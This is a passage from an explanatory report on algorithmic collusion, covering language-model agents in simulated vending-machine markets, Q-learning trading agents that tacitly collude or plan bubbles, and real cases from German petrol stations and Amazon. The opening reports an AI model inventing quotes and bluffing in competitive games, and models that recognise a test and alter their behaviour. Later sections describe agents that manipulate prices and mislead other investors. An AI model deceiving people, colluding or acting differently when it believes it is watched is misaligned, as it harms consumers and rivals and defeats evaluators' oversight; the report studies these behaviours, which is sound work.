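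Awareness might instead make an agent behave better, because it assumes that someone is checking. That could explain some of Opus 5.5's refusals to collude. It explains the invented quotes less well, unless the model thought its examiners would object to price-fixing but not to bluffing. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechFeed points out that this need not contradict the July games, because Anthropic used standard audits, which lacked the arena's combination of rivals, a profit goal and weak supervision.

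The problem has grown with newer models. During its solo run, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, recalled the research paper about the benchmark, including that every product has a preset price sensitivity. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, reports that the model took a supplier's closure for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. The model was partly right, since Andon Labs does build such problems into the simulation. But it became so cautious that it placed only small orders, missed wholesale prices and came twelfth.

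Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* avoids this problem by having agents start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. But those businesses include a printer of funeral programmes and a translation service, so the agents share almost no customers and have little reason to fix prices with one another.

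## Trading agents in financial markets

Vending machine customers bring new money into the market, so all the competing agents can finish richer. Short-term trading brings in no new money. If A buys a share from B for 100 and the share turns out to be worth 103, A has gained 3 and B has lost 3. Traders' gains and losses against the eventual value add up to zero, however many people trade and at whatever prices.

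Broker and exchange fees make the total slightly negative. Dividends don't change it, because the company pays them whether or not anyone trades. But this total leaves out the benefit of lower risk. A farmer who expects wheat to fetch 100 at harvest may agree in advance to sell it for 97. On average the buyer gains 3 and the farmer loses 3, but the farmer is protected if the price collapses, so both may want the deal. Traders with nothing to insure can only profit from someone else's loss, so they can collude only if a third party pays, as the first section showed.

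### How an informed trader makes money

Albert Kyle's 1985 model, the basis of the trading game that Tran and Yu gave to language models, shows who that third party usually is. Suppose a share is worth either 110 or 90, with equal chances, and one informed trader knows which. Noise traders, who might be investing a bonus or raising cash for a house, together either buy or sell 1,000 shares, also with equal chances. The market maker, who sees only the total of all the orders, sets the price at the share's average value given that total:

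price = 100 + 0.005 × net number of shares bought

| Value | Informed trader | Noise traders | Price | Informed trader earns | Noise traders earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | buys 1,000 | buy 1,000 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | buys 1,000 | sell 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| 90 | sells 1,000 | buy 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| 90 | sells 1,000 | sell 1,000 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the informed trader earns 5,000 a round, the noise traders lose 5,000 and the market maker breaks even. When the informed trader and the noise traders all buy, the market maker can tell from the total order of 2,000 that the news is good. The informed trader profits only when the noise traders happen to trade in the opposite direction, which hides its order.

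A bigger order would not raise the trader's expected profit. If the share is worth 110, an order for *x* shares raises the average price by 0.005*x*, so the expected profit is *x* × (10 − 0.005*x*). That is 3,750 for 500 shares, 5,000 for 1,000, and 3,750 again for 1,500. At 2,000 shares the expected profit is zero, because the order pushes the average price up to 110.

With two informed traders and the same pricing rule, each trader's order also spoils the price for the other:

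| Orders | Average price | First trader earns | Second trader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 667 and 667 (competition) | 106.67 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| 500 and 500 (cartel) | 105.00 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 750 and 500 (one breaks ranks) | 106.25 | 2,813 | 1,875 |

The traders collude here by trading cautiously on good information. If they could see each other's orders, a grim trigger strategy would sustain collusion at any discount factor above 0.53. But they see only the price. Cheating raises it by 1.25, while a typical order from the noise traders moves it by 5 in either direction. If those orders vary in size, one trader can hardly tell whether the other has cheated.

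### Speculators with a Q-table

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replace Kyle's informed trader with Q-learning agents, two in the main version. In each period the agents trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, whose exact value both observe. Each agent chooses among 15 order sizes based on the current value and the last period's value and price, so its Q-table has 46,500 cells. The discount factor is 0.95. A session ends when neither agent's preferred orders have changed for a million periods, which takes between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

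Dou and colleagues also added "information-insensitive investors", who ignore news about the asset, buying when its price is below the long-run average and selling when it is above. Some are small investors who follow price charts, and others are institutions hedging a risk. When there are many of them, the market maker can pass shares on to them, and each share ordered moves the price by a small fixed amount, as in the example with two traders. When there are few, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders, as in Kyle's original model.

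The profit-gain index from the first section, which measures collusion, averaged about 0.75 in a market with little noise and many information-insensitive investors. Collusion raised profits less than in the pricing experiments, even though the index was similar. A cartel of two traders earns only an eighth more than two competitors, so the agents' profits were about 10% above the competitive level. In the pricing duopoly of Calvano and colleagues, a full cartel would have earned 51% more than competitors.

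### A price that sets off punishment

In that quiet market, the agents behaved as if they had agreed on a limit for the price. Dou and colleagues let the trained agents run and then added an unexpected order from the noise traders, which pushed the price against the agents. The agents did not react when this order was worth 0.25% of an agent's usual order. After orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both agents traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount each time, and reacted more weakly in the period after that. When the researchers forced one agent to order too much, it gained at first, but then both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

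Under what economists call a price-trigger strategy, traders hold back until the price moves further than their restrained orders could have moved it. They then compete hard for a while before holding back again. Traders can follow this rule without knowing who cheated or whether anyone did.

According to Dou and colleagues, the agents learn to trade timidly after moderate price moves and aggressively after large ones, without any idea of punishment. Early in training, when orders are still random, aggressive orders look best. Once both agents trade aggressively, profits shrink, and the agents lower their estimates for those orders. Occasional experiments then raise their estimates for timid orders, but only when the last price moved moderately with the asset's value. Timid orders keep the next price move moderate too, so the situation recurs and strengthens the habit. After a large price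 move, aggressive trading remains the best choice, so the agents appear to be retaliating.

It is unclear how much of this is tacit collusion in the strict sense. Removing the last price from the agents' tables cut the index to zero, and in the quiet market the index rose with the discount factor. Both results fit a threat of punishment. But removing the last price also leaves each agent far fewer cells to learn, a problem that the memory comparison in the pricing duopoly shared. The sharp threshold may partly come from the set-up, because the agents record prices in only 31 steps, and a shock that leaves the price within the same step cannot affect their behaviour. The shocks against the speculators also don't show whether the agents punish aggression or just react to anything unusual. Pricing agents cut their prices even after a rival had raised its own. The equivalent test here would be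 to make one trader order too little.

### Artificial stupidity

In noisy markets, the agents earned supracompetitive profits without using a trigger strategy. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to place a larger order, it earned more at the other's expense, and the other did not respond. The first agent then returned to its smaller orders, even though the larger one had been more profitable. Varying the discount factor between 0.05 and 0.95 made little difference.

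The cause is a flaw in learning from noisy results. In the example, two traders each order 667 shares and earn 2,222 on average. If one cut its order to 500 while the other stayed at 667, it would average 2,083, which is 139 less. But noise traders shift the price by 5 either way, which changes the profit on 667 shares by 3,333. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.01, and ignoring later profits, five consecutive rounds of unfavorable price shifts reduce the agent's estimate for the larger order to 2,059, below the 2,083 for the smaller one. The agent then switches to ordering 500, and because it rarely tries 667 again, the low estimate remains uncorrected.

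Five lucky rounds would raise the estimate to about 2,386. The agent would then keep placing the order, see ordinary results and correct the estimate. The smaller order can have bad luck too, but its estimate moves less. Over millions of rounds, the agents therefore tend to discard aggressive orders that were good on average. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity". When both agents make the same mistake, both profit from it. Dou told Fortune that the agents "just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*).

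The same learning error lay behind the restraint of Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders.

### Noise, liquidity and who loses

Price triggers appeared only where noise was low and information-insensitive investors were common. Elsewhere, the mechanism was over-pruning. When there were many information-insensitive investors, the collusion index first fell as noise increased, because it became harder to infer the other agent's actions from prices, and then rose as noise made the learning errors worse. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes this as collusion at low and high noise "but not in the middle". In the 2025 paper, however, the index dips at intermediate noise levels but stays above zero.

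Price triggers also fail in a market like Kyle's, however little noise there is, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose the noise traders' typical order shrinks from 1,000 shares to 50. The market maker now suspects an informed trader behind every order and moves the price 20 times as far per share. The informed trader responds by ordering a twentieth as much. Noise still moves the price by 5, so a cheating partner is as hard to detect as before.

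Both kinds of restraint make the price a poorer guide to the asset's value. In the two-trader example, with a true value of 110, competition brings the price to 106.67 on average and a cartel only to 105. Dou and colleagues also found lower liquidity, meaning that the market absorbed random orders less easily. As the number of speculators rose from two to nine, prices became more informative and the index fell, though in the quiet market it began to fall only from four speculators upwards.

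The losers differed from market to market. The table gives average profits per period, with market makers close to zero throughout.

| Information-insensitive investors | Typical noise order | Each speculator | Information-insensitive investors earn | Noise traders earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.1 | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| Many | 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| Many | 250 | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few | 2 | 0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

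Most of these losses come from trading against better-informed speculators and would occur without collusion. The model's formulas imply that two competing speculators in the first market would earn about 49 each, so the other investors would still lose about 98. Collusion adds roughly 10 to that loss.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be "secret agreements without agreements". The objection is a good one when applied to over-pruning, the learning bias. Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if profits are above the competitive level and a trader could gain in the short run by hurting the others. They concede that the stricter usage of Calvano and colleagues might exclude the learning bias. The distinction between this bias and price triggers matters in practice, because Dou and colleagues warn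 that limiting an algorithm's memory could prevent price triggers but make the bias worse.

### Would real funds stay timid?

A trader who orders 750 shares against a partner's 500 earns 2,813 instead of 2,500, so a speculator with a better algorithm could profit from timid agents. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues argued that no speculator would adopt one, because its rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. This seems to overestimate how well the cartel would hold together. Each fund would gain by upgrading first, and restraint would require the kind of threat that the agents in noisy markets never learned to make. The agents in that version also had identical settings, which real competitors might share only if they bought from the same supplier.

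Training time is another difficulty. At a thousand trades a second, 20 million periods take under six hours, but 50 billion take more than a year and a half. Dou and colleagues reply that funds train their agents in simulated markets before using them. Those agents would then trade against unfamiliar ones, and the high prices of Q-learning sellers mostly collapsed when they changed partners. Price triggers may be just as fragile. Timid trading should survive better, since it doesn't depend on what the other agent does.

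Goldstein is more confident, arguing that algorithms, unlike human volunteers, behave the same in the laboratory and in the field because they cannot tell the difference. That is true of a Q-table, but real markets differ from the laboratory because conditions change and rivals rewrite their software. Some language-model agents also suspect that they are being tested, as some did in the vending-machine games.

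### Agents that plan a bubble

A simple Q-learner reacts to its current situation. In later work, the same group gave the speculators a planning module that anticipates how today's orders will change the situations in which they trade tomorrow. Besides these informed speculators, the market in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) has positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with too little capital to correct every mispricing.

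In a hypothetical example, good news raises a share's value from 100 to 104. Two speculators buy 100 shares each at an average price of 104. The feedback investors see the price rising and buy, which pushes it to 110. The speculators sell to them at an average of 109, and the price falls back to 104. Each speculator has made 500, and the feedback investors have together lost 1,000.

The plan is harder to sustain than a price agreement. Near the top, each speculator would like to sell just before the other, at 110, and leave its partner with perhaps 106. If both foresee this, each wants to sell earlier still, and the bubble may end before it has grown. Punishment is also weak, because if no large bubble forms, the speculator who spoiled it has little to lose. Dou found that when feedback trading was strong, the planning agents nevertheless learned to buy and sell together without communicating,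 by using a more complicated form of price trigger. In Goldstein's account, the agents pushed the price up further than a genuine rise in value justified and then brought it back to that value, while Q-learners without the planning module did not.

This is the clearest case in finance of learning agents making money by misleading other investors, though the basic idea is much older. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann with showing that rational speculators may amplify feedback trading, and it derives a similar result for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker.

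A single trader can sometimes manipulate prices. Suppose a share's price starts at 100 and an order for *n* shares moves it by the square root of *n*. A trader who buys nine shares one at a time pays 101, 102 and so on up to 109, an average of 105. Selling all nine at once lowers the price by only 3, so they sell for 106 each, for a total profit of 9. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) compares a learning trader with a conventional one that knows the right model but has to estimate its parameters from limited data. The paper shows that learning algorithms can exploit markets where price impact is not proportional to order size.

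Language-model traders could lose money in such schemes. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that they expect recent price changes to continue, as many human investors do, but act on those expectations far more consistently than humans. This makes them much like feedback investors, though instructions in the prompt can change the behavior.

### Selling ahead of a desperate trader

A fund may be forced to sell to repay its lenders, which makes it an easier target than feedback investors, who choose to buy. Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Heje Pedersen analysed this in *Predatory Trading* (2005). When large traders know that another must sell, they sell first, wait for the price to collapse and then buy back.

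Suppose a share is worth 100, and every 100 shares sold lower its price by 1 until someone buys them back. A distressed fund has to sell 1,000 shares:

| | Without a predator | With a predator |
|---|---|---|
| Predator sells 500 shares | – | at 97.50 on average |
| Fund sells 1,000 shares | at 95 on average | at 90 on average |
| Predator buys back 500 shares | – | at 87.50 on average |
| Fund's loss against the value of 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
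| Predator's gain | – | 5,000 |

The predator's gain equals the fund's additional loss. The predator also stops buying when the fund most needs a buyer. With more predators, each tries to sell before the others and buy back sooner, and this competition reduces their profits.

Predators can also cause the distress. Suppose another fund owns 3,000 of these shares and owes 280,000. Its lender will force a sale if the price falls below 93.33, because the shares would then be worth less than the debt. A predator sells 700 shares at an average of 96.50, pushing the price to 93. The lender forces the fund to sell all its shares at an average of 78, which raises only 234,000 and leaves the fund bankrupt. The predator then buys back its 700 shares at an average of 66.50 and makes 21,000. If the fund had survived, the predator could have bought the shares back for what it sold them for, losing only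 its fees.

In predatory pricing, the attacker gives up profit for months and recoups it only if the rival stays out of the market. A predatory trader, by contrast, profits while its victim is failing and doesn't need the market to itself afterwards, so new competitors, the main protection against predatory pricing, are less of an obstacle. The trader does need to know who is in trouble and have enough capital to move the price.

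Repeated dealing can restrain predatory trading. Bruce Carlin, Miguel Sousa Lobo and S. Viswanathan showed in 2007 that large traders may spare a distressed rival because they expect to need the same help one day, though this cooperation breaks down when enough money is at stake. Dou and colleagues list their model among those in which a threat of punishment sustains high trading profits. Because the cooperation protects distressed traders, a rule that ended all tacit cooperation could make some crises worse.

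The trading agents in this section have not been shown to learn predatory trading. Dou and colleagues' Q-learning speculators have no debts or lenders, and each asset expires before anyone could be forced out of a position. The planning agents come closer because they build and unwind positions together, but their victims are feedback investors, not forced sellers. The skills are similar enough that an experiment would be worth running. A planning agent would have to sell, wait and buy back, with a fund's forced sale replacing the feedback investors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) gives a reason to worry about funds run by people, because an agent may become good at predicting what people will do while people may have no reliable way to predict the agent.

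### Wealth moves to the better forecaster

Traders can also ruin one another slowly and unintentionally. Over many bets, money passes from worse forecasters to better ones. Economists call this market selection, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when it happens, most fully in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006).

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in each round. A knows this, while B believes the chance is 50%. Both start with 100 and divide their whole wealth between "yes" and "no" according to their beliefs. A puts 60 on yes and 40 on no, and B puts 50 on each. The winning side shares the pot of 200 in proportion to its stakes. After a yes, A has 109.10 and B has 90.90. After a no, A has 88.90 and B has 111.10. The ratio of A's wealth to B's is therefore multiplied by 1.2 after a yes and by 0.8 after a no. Its typical growth per round is

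0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.020

or about 2%. After 100 typical rounds, A has seven and a half times as much as B, and after 500 rounds, B has almost nothing. B is never cheated and never faces a predator.

The result requires that traders can bet on every outcome that matters to them, are equally patient, and choose their bets sensibly given what they believe. The economy's total wealth must also stay within fixed limits. Under these conditions, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in the long run.

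A trader with better forecasts can still lose to a more patient one. If A spends 5% of its wealth in each round and B only 2%, A falls behind by about 3% a round, which is more than its better forecasts earn, and B ends up with nearly all the wealth. Accurate forecasts don't protect a reckless trader either. If A staked everything on yes because yes is more likely, it would have a 40% chance of losing it all in the first round. De Long and colleagues found in 1991 that overconfident traders can come to dominate the market's wealth, because they take more risk and risk pays on average, at least while their own trades don't affect prices. Where traders can't bet on every outcome, selection for accurate traders may fail altogether. A trader with a tiny share of the wealth can also still influence some prices.

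The experiments of Dou and colleagues do not include selection. Noise traders who lose 125 in one period place orders of the same typical size in the next, and the speculators' profits don't let them trade more. Real noise traders do run out of money, though new ones arrive, and those who trade for insurance may accept a steady loss. This omission matters most for the planned bubbles, which need investors who keep chasing rising prices after losing money by doing so. It also matters for the timid speculators. If profits gave a trader more capital, a fund that had not learned to be timid could use the profits left by its rivals' restraint to grow faster than they did.

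## What pricing software has done in real markets

Researchers who study real markets can rarely find out what software a firm runs, let alone inspect its Q-table or notes. They work from prices, sometimes costs, and occasionally a company's internal documents. This evidence shows fairly convincingly that pricing software can raise prices. There is much less evidence that it has ruined a rival, and in the best-known case people made the important decisions.

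### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public database within a minute. The government introduced the database in 2013 to help drivers find cheap fuel, but it also lets a station's software track every rival's prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these prices to test whether margins rose after AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

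Stations don't disclose whether they use such software, so the researchers had to infer it. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked at three habits: how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how fast it reacted to a rival. For each habit, they used a statistical test to find the week between 2016 and 2018 when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They classed a station as an adopter if two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. They found 3,323 adopters among some 16,000 stations, and more than half of the adopters had changed in the spring or summer of 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023), reports that the journal version uses four habits, including reactions to the oil price and the weather, and counts about 20% of stations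 as adopters.

Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competition, so simply comparing them with other stations would be misleading. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand that subsidises the software makes adoption more likely at each of its stations, for reasons unrelated to any one station's local market.

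By this method, adopting the software raised a station's margin by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%. Average margins didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. If the gains had come only from better demand prediction, these stations should have gained too. The effect was clearest in postcodes with exactly two stations, where margins didn't change when one station adopted the software but rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, when both did.

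That last figure is imprecise. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets, and the study's standard errors are consistent with anything from 10% to 66%. The figure has also changed between versions, from 28% in the working paper that Assad posted in 2020 to "almost 40 percent" in Clark and Ershov's summary, which includes markets with three stations. Ershov gave 30% in a 2024 talk for the marketing institute MSI. The finding that every station must adopt has not changed between versions.

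### A year before margins rose

Margins rose gradually after the second station adopted the software. They were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months and 1.2 cents in the next six, though neither increase was significant at the 95% level. After a year, the increase was 3.9 cents. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude, since Q-learning agents also learn slowly. They add that programs that had merely failed to compete would have had high margins from the start. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because prices in the Q-learning experiments also rose during training, yet the later audit found little effective punishment behind them.

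Pricing behaviour changed along with margins. Once both stations had adopted pricing software, the chance that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but the chance of matching a price increase did not rise. Before adoption, the station that was usually more expensive had been the cheaper one on about three days a month, and this practically stopped once both had adopted.

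A quick response to every price cut makes undercutting unprofitable, as with GPT-5.2 in Tran and Yu's test. But reaction speed was one of the behaviours the petrol researchers used to identify adopters, so faster responses are partly built into the result. A fixed rule to match any price cut would also produce the pattern. Unlike Tran and Yu, the petrol researchers could not force a price cut and observe the response.

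### What the petrol study could have got wrong

The inference could have missed some adopters and included stations that changed their habits for other reasons. Missed adopters would make the estimated effect on a station too small. A station might also look like an adopter because it was reacting to a rival's new software, but in 390 of the two-station markets only one station changed its habits, so this can't have happened routinely.

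A new pricing policy at a brand's headquarters would be harder to rule out. If managers told all their stations to change prices more often and aim for higher margins, the method would record this as adoption of pricing software, and comparing by brand would not correct the error. But such a policy should have raised margins even where only one station's brand had adopted it, which counts against this explanation. Another possible cause, Shell's promise to match nearby prices, doesn't explain the result, which held when the researchers left out markets with Shell stations.

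The software the stations used is also uncertain. A German trade magazine reported in 2017 that a program from the Danish company a2i was available in Germany, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. A technical description of a2i's program mentions a neural network that learns from past sales, but doesn't mention experimenting with prices as a Q-learning agent does. No one knows whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier. The study is therefore good evidence that something like pricing software softened competition, but weaker evidence that the software learned to do so on its own.

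Faster repricing alone might also raise prices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that if one firm can reprice faster than its rivals, all of them can end up charging more without colluding. A slow firm knows that a faster rival will respond to any price cut at once, so it has less reason to make one. This theory doesn't fit the petrol stations well, because margins at a station without the software didn't change when its neighbour adopted it.

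### Sellers that push the price back up

For some online sellers, the rules their pricing software follows are known. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by the economist Leon Musolff, uses data from a company that sets prices for independent sellers on Amazon. Several sellers often offer the same item, and most purchases go to the one Amazon puts in the "Buy Box", the panel with the purchase button. Amazon usually chooses the cheapest offer. The company's software receives an alert within seconds of a rival's price change and sets a new price in response.

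Sellers that began using repricing software cut their prices by 17%, and market prices fell by nearly 10%. But two programs that always undercut each other soon reach the lowest price their owners allow. Software suppliers therefore offer a "reset", in which the program returns to a high price, either once the price has fallen far enough or at a set hour, and waits for rivals to follow.

An example from Musolff's model shows why this works. Two sellers with no costs take turns setting their prices. The cheaper seller makes all the sales, and the quantity sold is 20 minus its price. A monopolist would charge 10 and earn 100. The first seller undercuts by 1 until its price would fall to 4, and then resets to 16. The second always undercuts by 1. After each reset, the price falls by 1 each turn from 15 to 5, and then the first seller resets again. Buyers pay 9.6 on average, and the sellers together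 earn 89% of the monopoly profit. The first seller gets 43% of their joint profit and the second gets 57%, much as Gemini earned less than DeepSeek in Lee's market.

The average price is high because one seller's rule keeps raising the price and its rival's rule keeps following just below it. This is not tacit collusion by the definition used here, because neither program can punish the other. In the model, prices even fall to cost if both sellers reset.

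To test whether resets cause rivals to raise their prices, Musolff used a fault in the company's system. The system was sometimes overloaded and missed scheduled resets, usually for reasons unrelated to the product. On days when a reset went through, the seller's own price was 7.7% higher and its competitors' prices were 1.2% higher. Adopting a resetting strategy had a larger effect in the long run, raising prices by 11.4% in markets with fewer than six serious competitors.

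All of this software followed fixed rules, with sellers choosing the minimum price, the maximum price and often the time of the reset. Day-long cycles almost always restarted around 4 a.m. Chicago time, when few people were shopping. Price cycles were rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using such software.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) combines simulations with Amazon data and finds a case in which learning software might lower prices. The simulated sellers choose both a price and a bid for advertising space. When shoppers find it hard to search, the sellers learn to bid less, which reduces their costs and so their prices. In the Amazon data, heavier use of algorithms also goes with lower prices where searching is hard. But Zhao and Berman had to estimate both algorithm use and search difficulty,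 so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the failed resets.

### Amazon and Diapers.com

The best-documented price war involving pricing software ended with Amazon taking over the start-up Quidsi. Quidsi ran Diapers.com, a fast-growing online shop for baby products. According to Brad Stone's *The Everything Store* (2013), a history of Amazon, Quidsi's founders told Amazon in 2009 that they wanted to stay independent. Amazon soon cut its diaper prices by up to 30%. When Quidsi changed its own prices as a test, Amazon's prices followed.

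Quidsi's managers estimated that Amazon would lose $100 million on diapers in three months. In 2020, the majority staff of the US House antitrust subcommittee reported, partly from Amazon's internal documents, that Amazon was willing to lose more than $200 million in a single month. The second figure is at least six times the first per month, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Amazon bought Quidsi in late 2010 for about $545 million, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, allowed the deal. Amazon closed Diapers.com in 2017, saying it was unprofitable.

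At a 2020 hearing, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, could not recall the details but described using diapers to attract new families as a traditional idea. That is fair as far as it goes, because a shop can sensibly lose money on diapers if parents then buy everything else there, and it would do so even if it could never drive its rival out of business.

The software only followed a fixed rule, tracking Quidsi's prices and matching them, while people picked the target, accepted the losses and negotiated the purchase. Amazon both fought Quidsi on price and bought it. McGee had argued that buying a rival makes more sense than fighting it, but a price war can also lower the purchase price. If the war costs 100 and makes the rival 150 cheaper to buy, the winner is 50 ahead even before it raises prices.

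It is less clear whether Amazon recouped its losses by charging buyers more. The House report says that Amazon later cut back the discounts it had used against Diapers.com. But large retailers such as Walmart kept selling diapers, and Quidsi co-founder Marc Lore later started another online retailer, Jet.com, which Walmart bought for more than $3 billion in 2016.

### Project Nessie

The FTC's main case against Amazon alleges that the company used a pricing program called Project Nessie to raise prices. According to the complaint, Nessie predicted which products other online shops would make more expensive if Amazon did so first. Amazon then raised those prices and kept them up once the others had followed. The FTC alleges that this took more than $1 billion from American households, and that Amazon switched Nessie off during its Prime Day sales and the holiday season, when it expected more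 attention.

Suppose Amazon and another shop both charge 20, and Amazon raises its price to 21. If the other shop's software copies the increase, both earn 1 more per sale without having communicated. If the other shop stays at 20, Amazon can go back down after losing a few sales. The hard part is knowing which shops will follow, which Nessie allegedly predicted.

Amazon says that Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from producing unsustainably low prices, and that it scrapped the program years ago because it didn't work as intended. A program that ends a downward spiral by raising the price and waiting for others to follow would fit both sides' descriptions. The dispute is about whether prices ended above the competitive level. Nessie's predictions may have come from learning software, but the public allegations don't show that the software discovered the strategy by itself, and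 people decided when to switch it on.

No court has ruled on whether Nessie was illegal. The FTC sued in September 2023, and a judge allowed its claims to proceed a year later. On October 16, 2026, Amazon asked the court to dismiss part of the case, according to Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign page. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides filed their final pretrial answers on November 25, and that a trial without a jury is due to begin in Seattle on March 29, 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a related California case should push that date back.

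The case is mostly about conduct other than Nessie. The FTC and the states suing with it estimate that Amazon's rules on other sellers' prices cost consumers more than $11 billion a year, a figure that does not include Nessie's effect. Under one of these rules, Amazon removes a seller's offer from the Buy Box if it finds a lower price on another site, which discourages sellers from offering discounts elsewhere. The FTC sued Amazon again in August 2026, over the prices of advertisements (*The U.S. sues Amazon again*, Selyukh, 2026).

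### Why predation is harder to find

None of these cases shows software learning to drive out a rival, as Pieroth and colleagues' agents did. This is only weak evidence that pricing software never does so, because predation is much harder to detect in market data than high prices are.

The petrol researchers knew the wholesale price of fuel, so they could measure margins. A high margin that lasts for a year is visible in the averages, but a predator's low margin looks like ordinary competition. A station that cuts its margin from 8 cents to 2 when a new station opens next door may be competing for customers, punishing the newcomer for undercutting it, or trying to close it down. Pieroth and colleagues could compare their market with one that no firm can leave, but researchers can't rerun a real market to make that comparison.

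If the newcomer closes, the cause may be an expired lease, a bad location or too much debt. Researchers can compare many closures, but they seldom know a firm's cash reserves or unit costs. Without the predator's costs, they can't measure what it sacrificed by cutting its price, since a price that would ruin one firm may be profitable for another. The problem is worse in online retail, because a seller that disappears from a product page may just have sold its stock.

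A firm can also recoup its losses unnoticed, by buying a rival for less or charging more for other products. A firm with a reputation for price wars may never need to start another, in which case its prices would not be low. Interviews and internal documents revealed the Diapers.com case, whereas prices alone would have shown only that a large shop was selling diapers cheaply.

### How many firms use pricing agents

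There is no public count of firms that use learning software to set prices. The available figures mostly cover software of any kind. A European Commission inquiry in 2017 found that a majority of online retailers tracked their competitors' prices, and that about two thirds used software. Oxera's *The risks of using algorithms in business* (2020) cites the inquiry as evidence that retailers use algorithms to monitor prices, while others cite it as evidence that they use software to set them. Such summaries also leave unclear whether the two thirds refers to all retailers or only to those that tracked prices. Fisher (2025) describes an "explosion" in the use of pricing algorithms over the past twelve years, especially on online platforms and in housing, ride sharing and online retail.

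Suppliers' advertising is a poor guide to how much of this software learns. Some services for Amazon sellers are advertised as using machine learning or game theory, but their settings mostly control how far to undercut and what to do at the minimum price. Amazon has offered sellers a free undercutting tool since 2016.

Pricing software can run unsupervised even if it follows a fixed rule and doesn't learn. One supplier of petrol software says that 80 to 90% of station owners don't adjust its default settings. In the laboratory experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, by contrast, participants repeatedly overrode their pricing algorithm, and others deliberately undercut it, which lowered prices and discouraged further adoption. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software, which would also show how often neighbouring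 stations rent the same program.

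## Market rules that change the outcome in experiments

In a simulated market, researchers can change one rule, keep everything else the same and see whether prices fall, which they can't do in a real market. They have tested rules for online platforms, auctions and the agents themselves, mostly to bring down high prices. The best-known proposals against predatory pricing are older than these experiments, and there seems to be no published test of them with learning agents.

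### Showing buyers only the cheaper sellers

A shopping site decides which sellers its visitors see. In *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) used Q-learning agents to test two rules for doing this. Under the simpler rule, buyers see only the cheapest seller, much as in Amazon's Buy Box. A seller that undercuts its rival by a cent then gets every customer, even if the two products differ, so sellers who compete end up charging no more than their costs.

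Sellers can still collude under the rule by charging the same high price and letting chance decide who gets the display slot. For two sellers, the threshold for sustaining collusion is a discount factor of 0.5, the same as for identical goods. Buyers may be worse off even if the rule lowers the cartel's price. In the logit duopoly, a cartel charges 1.925 when buyers see both products and 1.80 when they see one. By the demand formula, the average buyer's surplus still falls from 0.327 to 0.291, because some buyers would have preferred the product they no longer see.

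The Q-learning agents behaved much like this cartel. When every buyer saw only one seller, prices fell by 7%, and so did buyers' surplus. When the products were more similar, prices fell by 8% and buyers' surplus rose by 35%, because buyers lose little from having less choice when products are nearly the same. Johnson and colleagues then showed 70% of buyers a single seller and varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration. The rule helped buyers in about 14% of these settings when the products differed a lot, and in about 82% when they were similar. With three sellers of quite different products, it never helped buyers.

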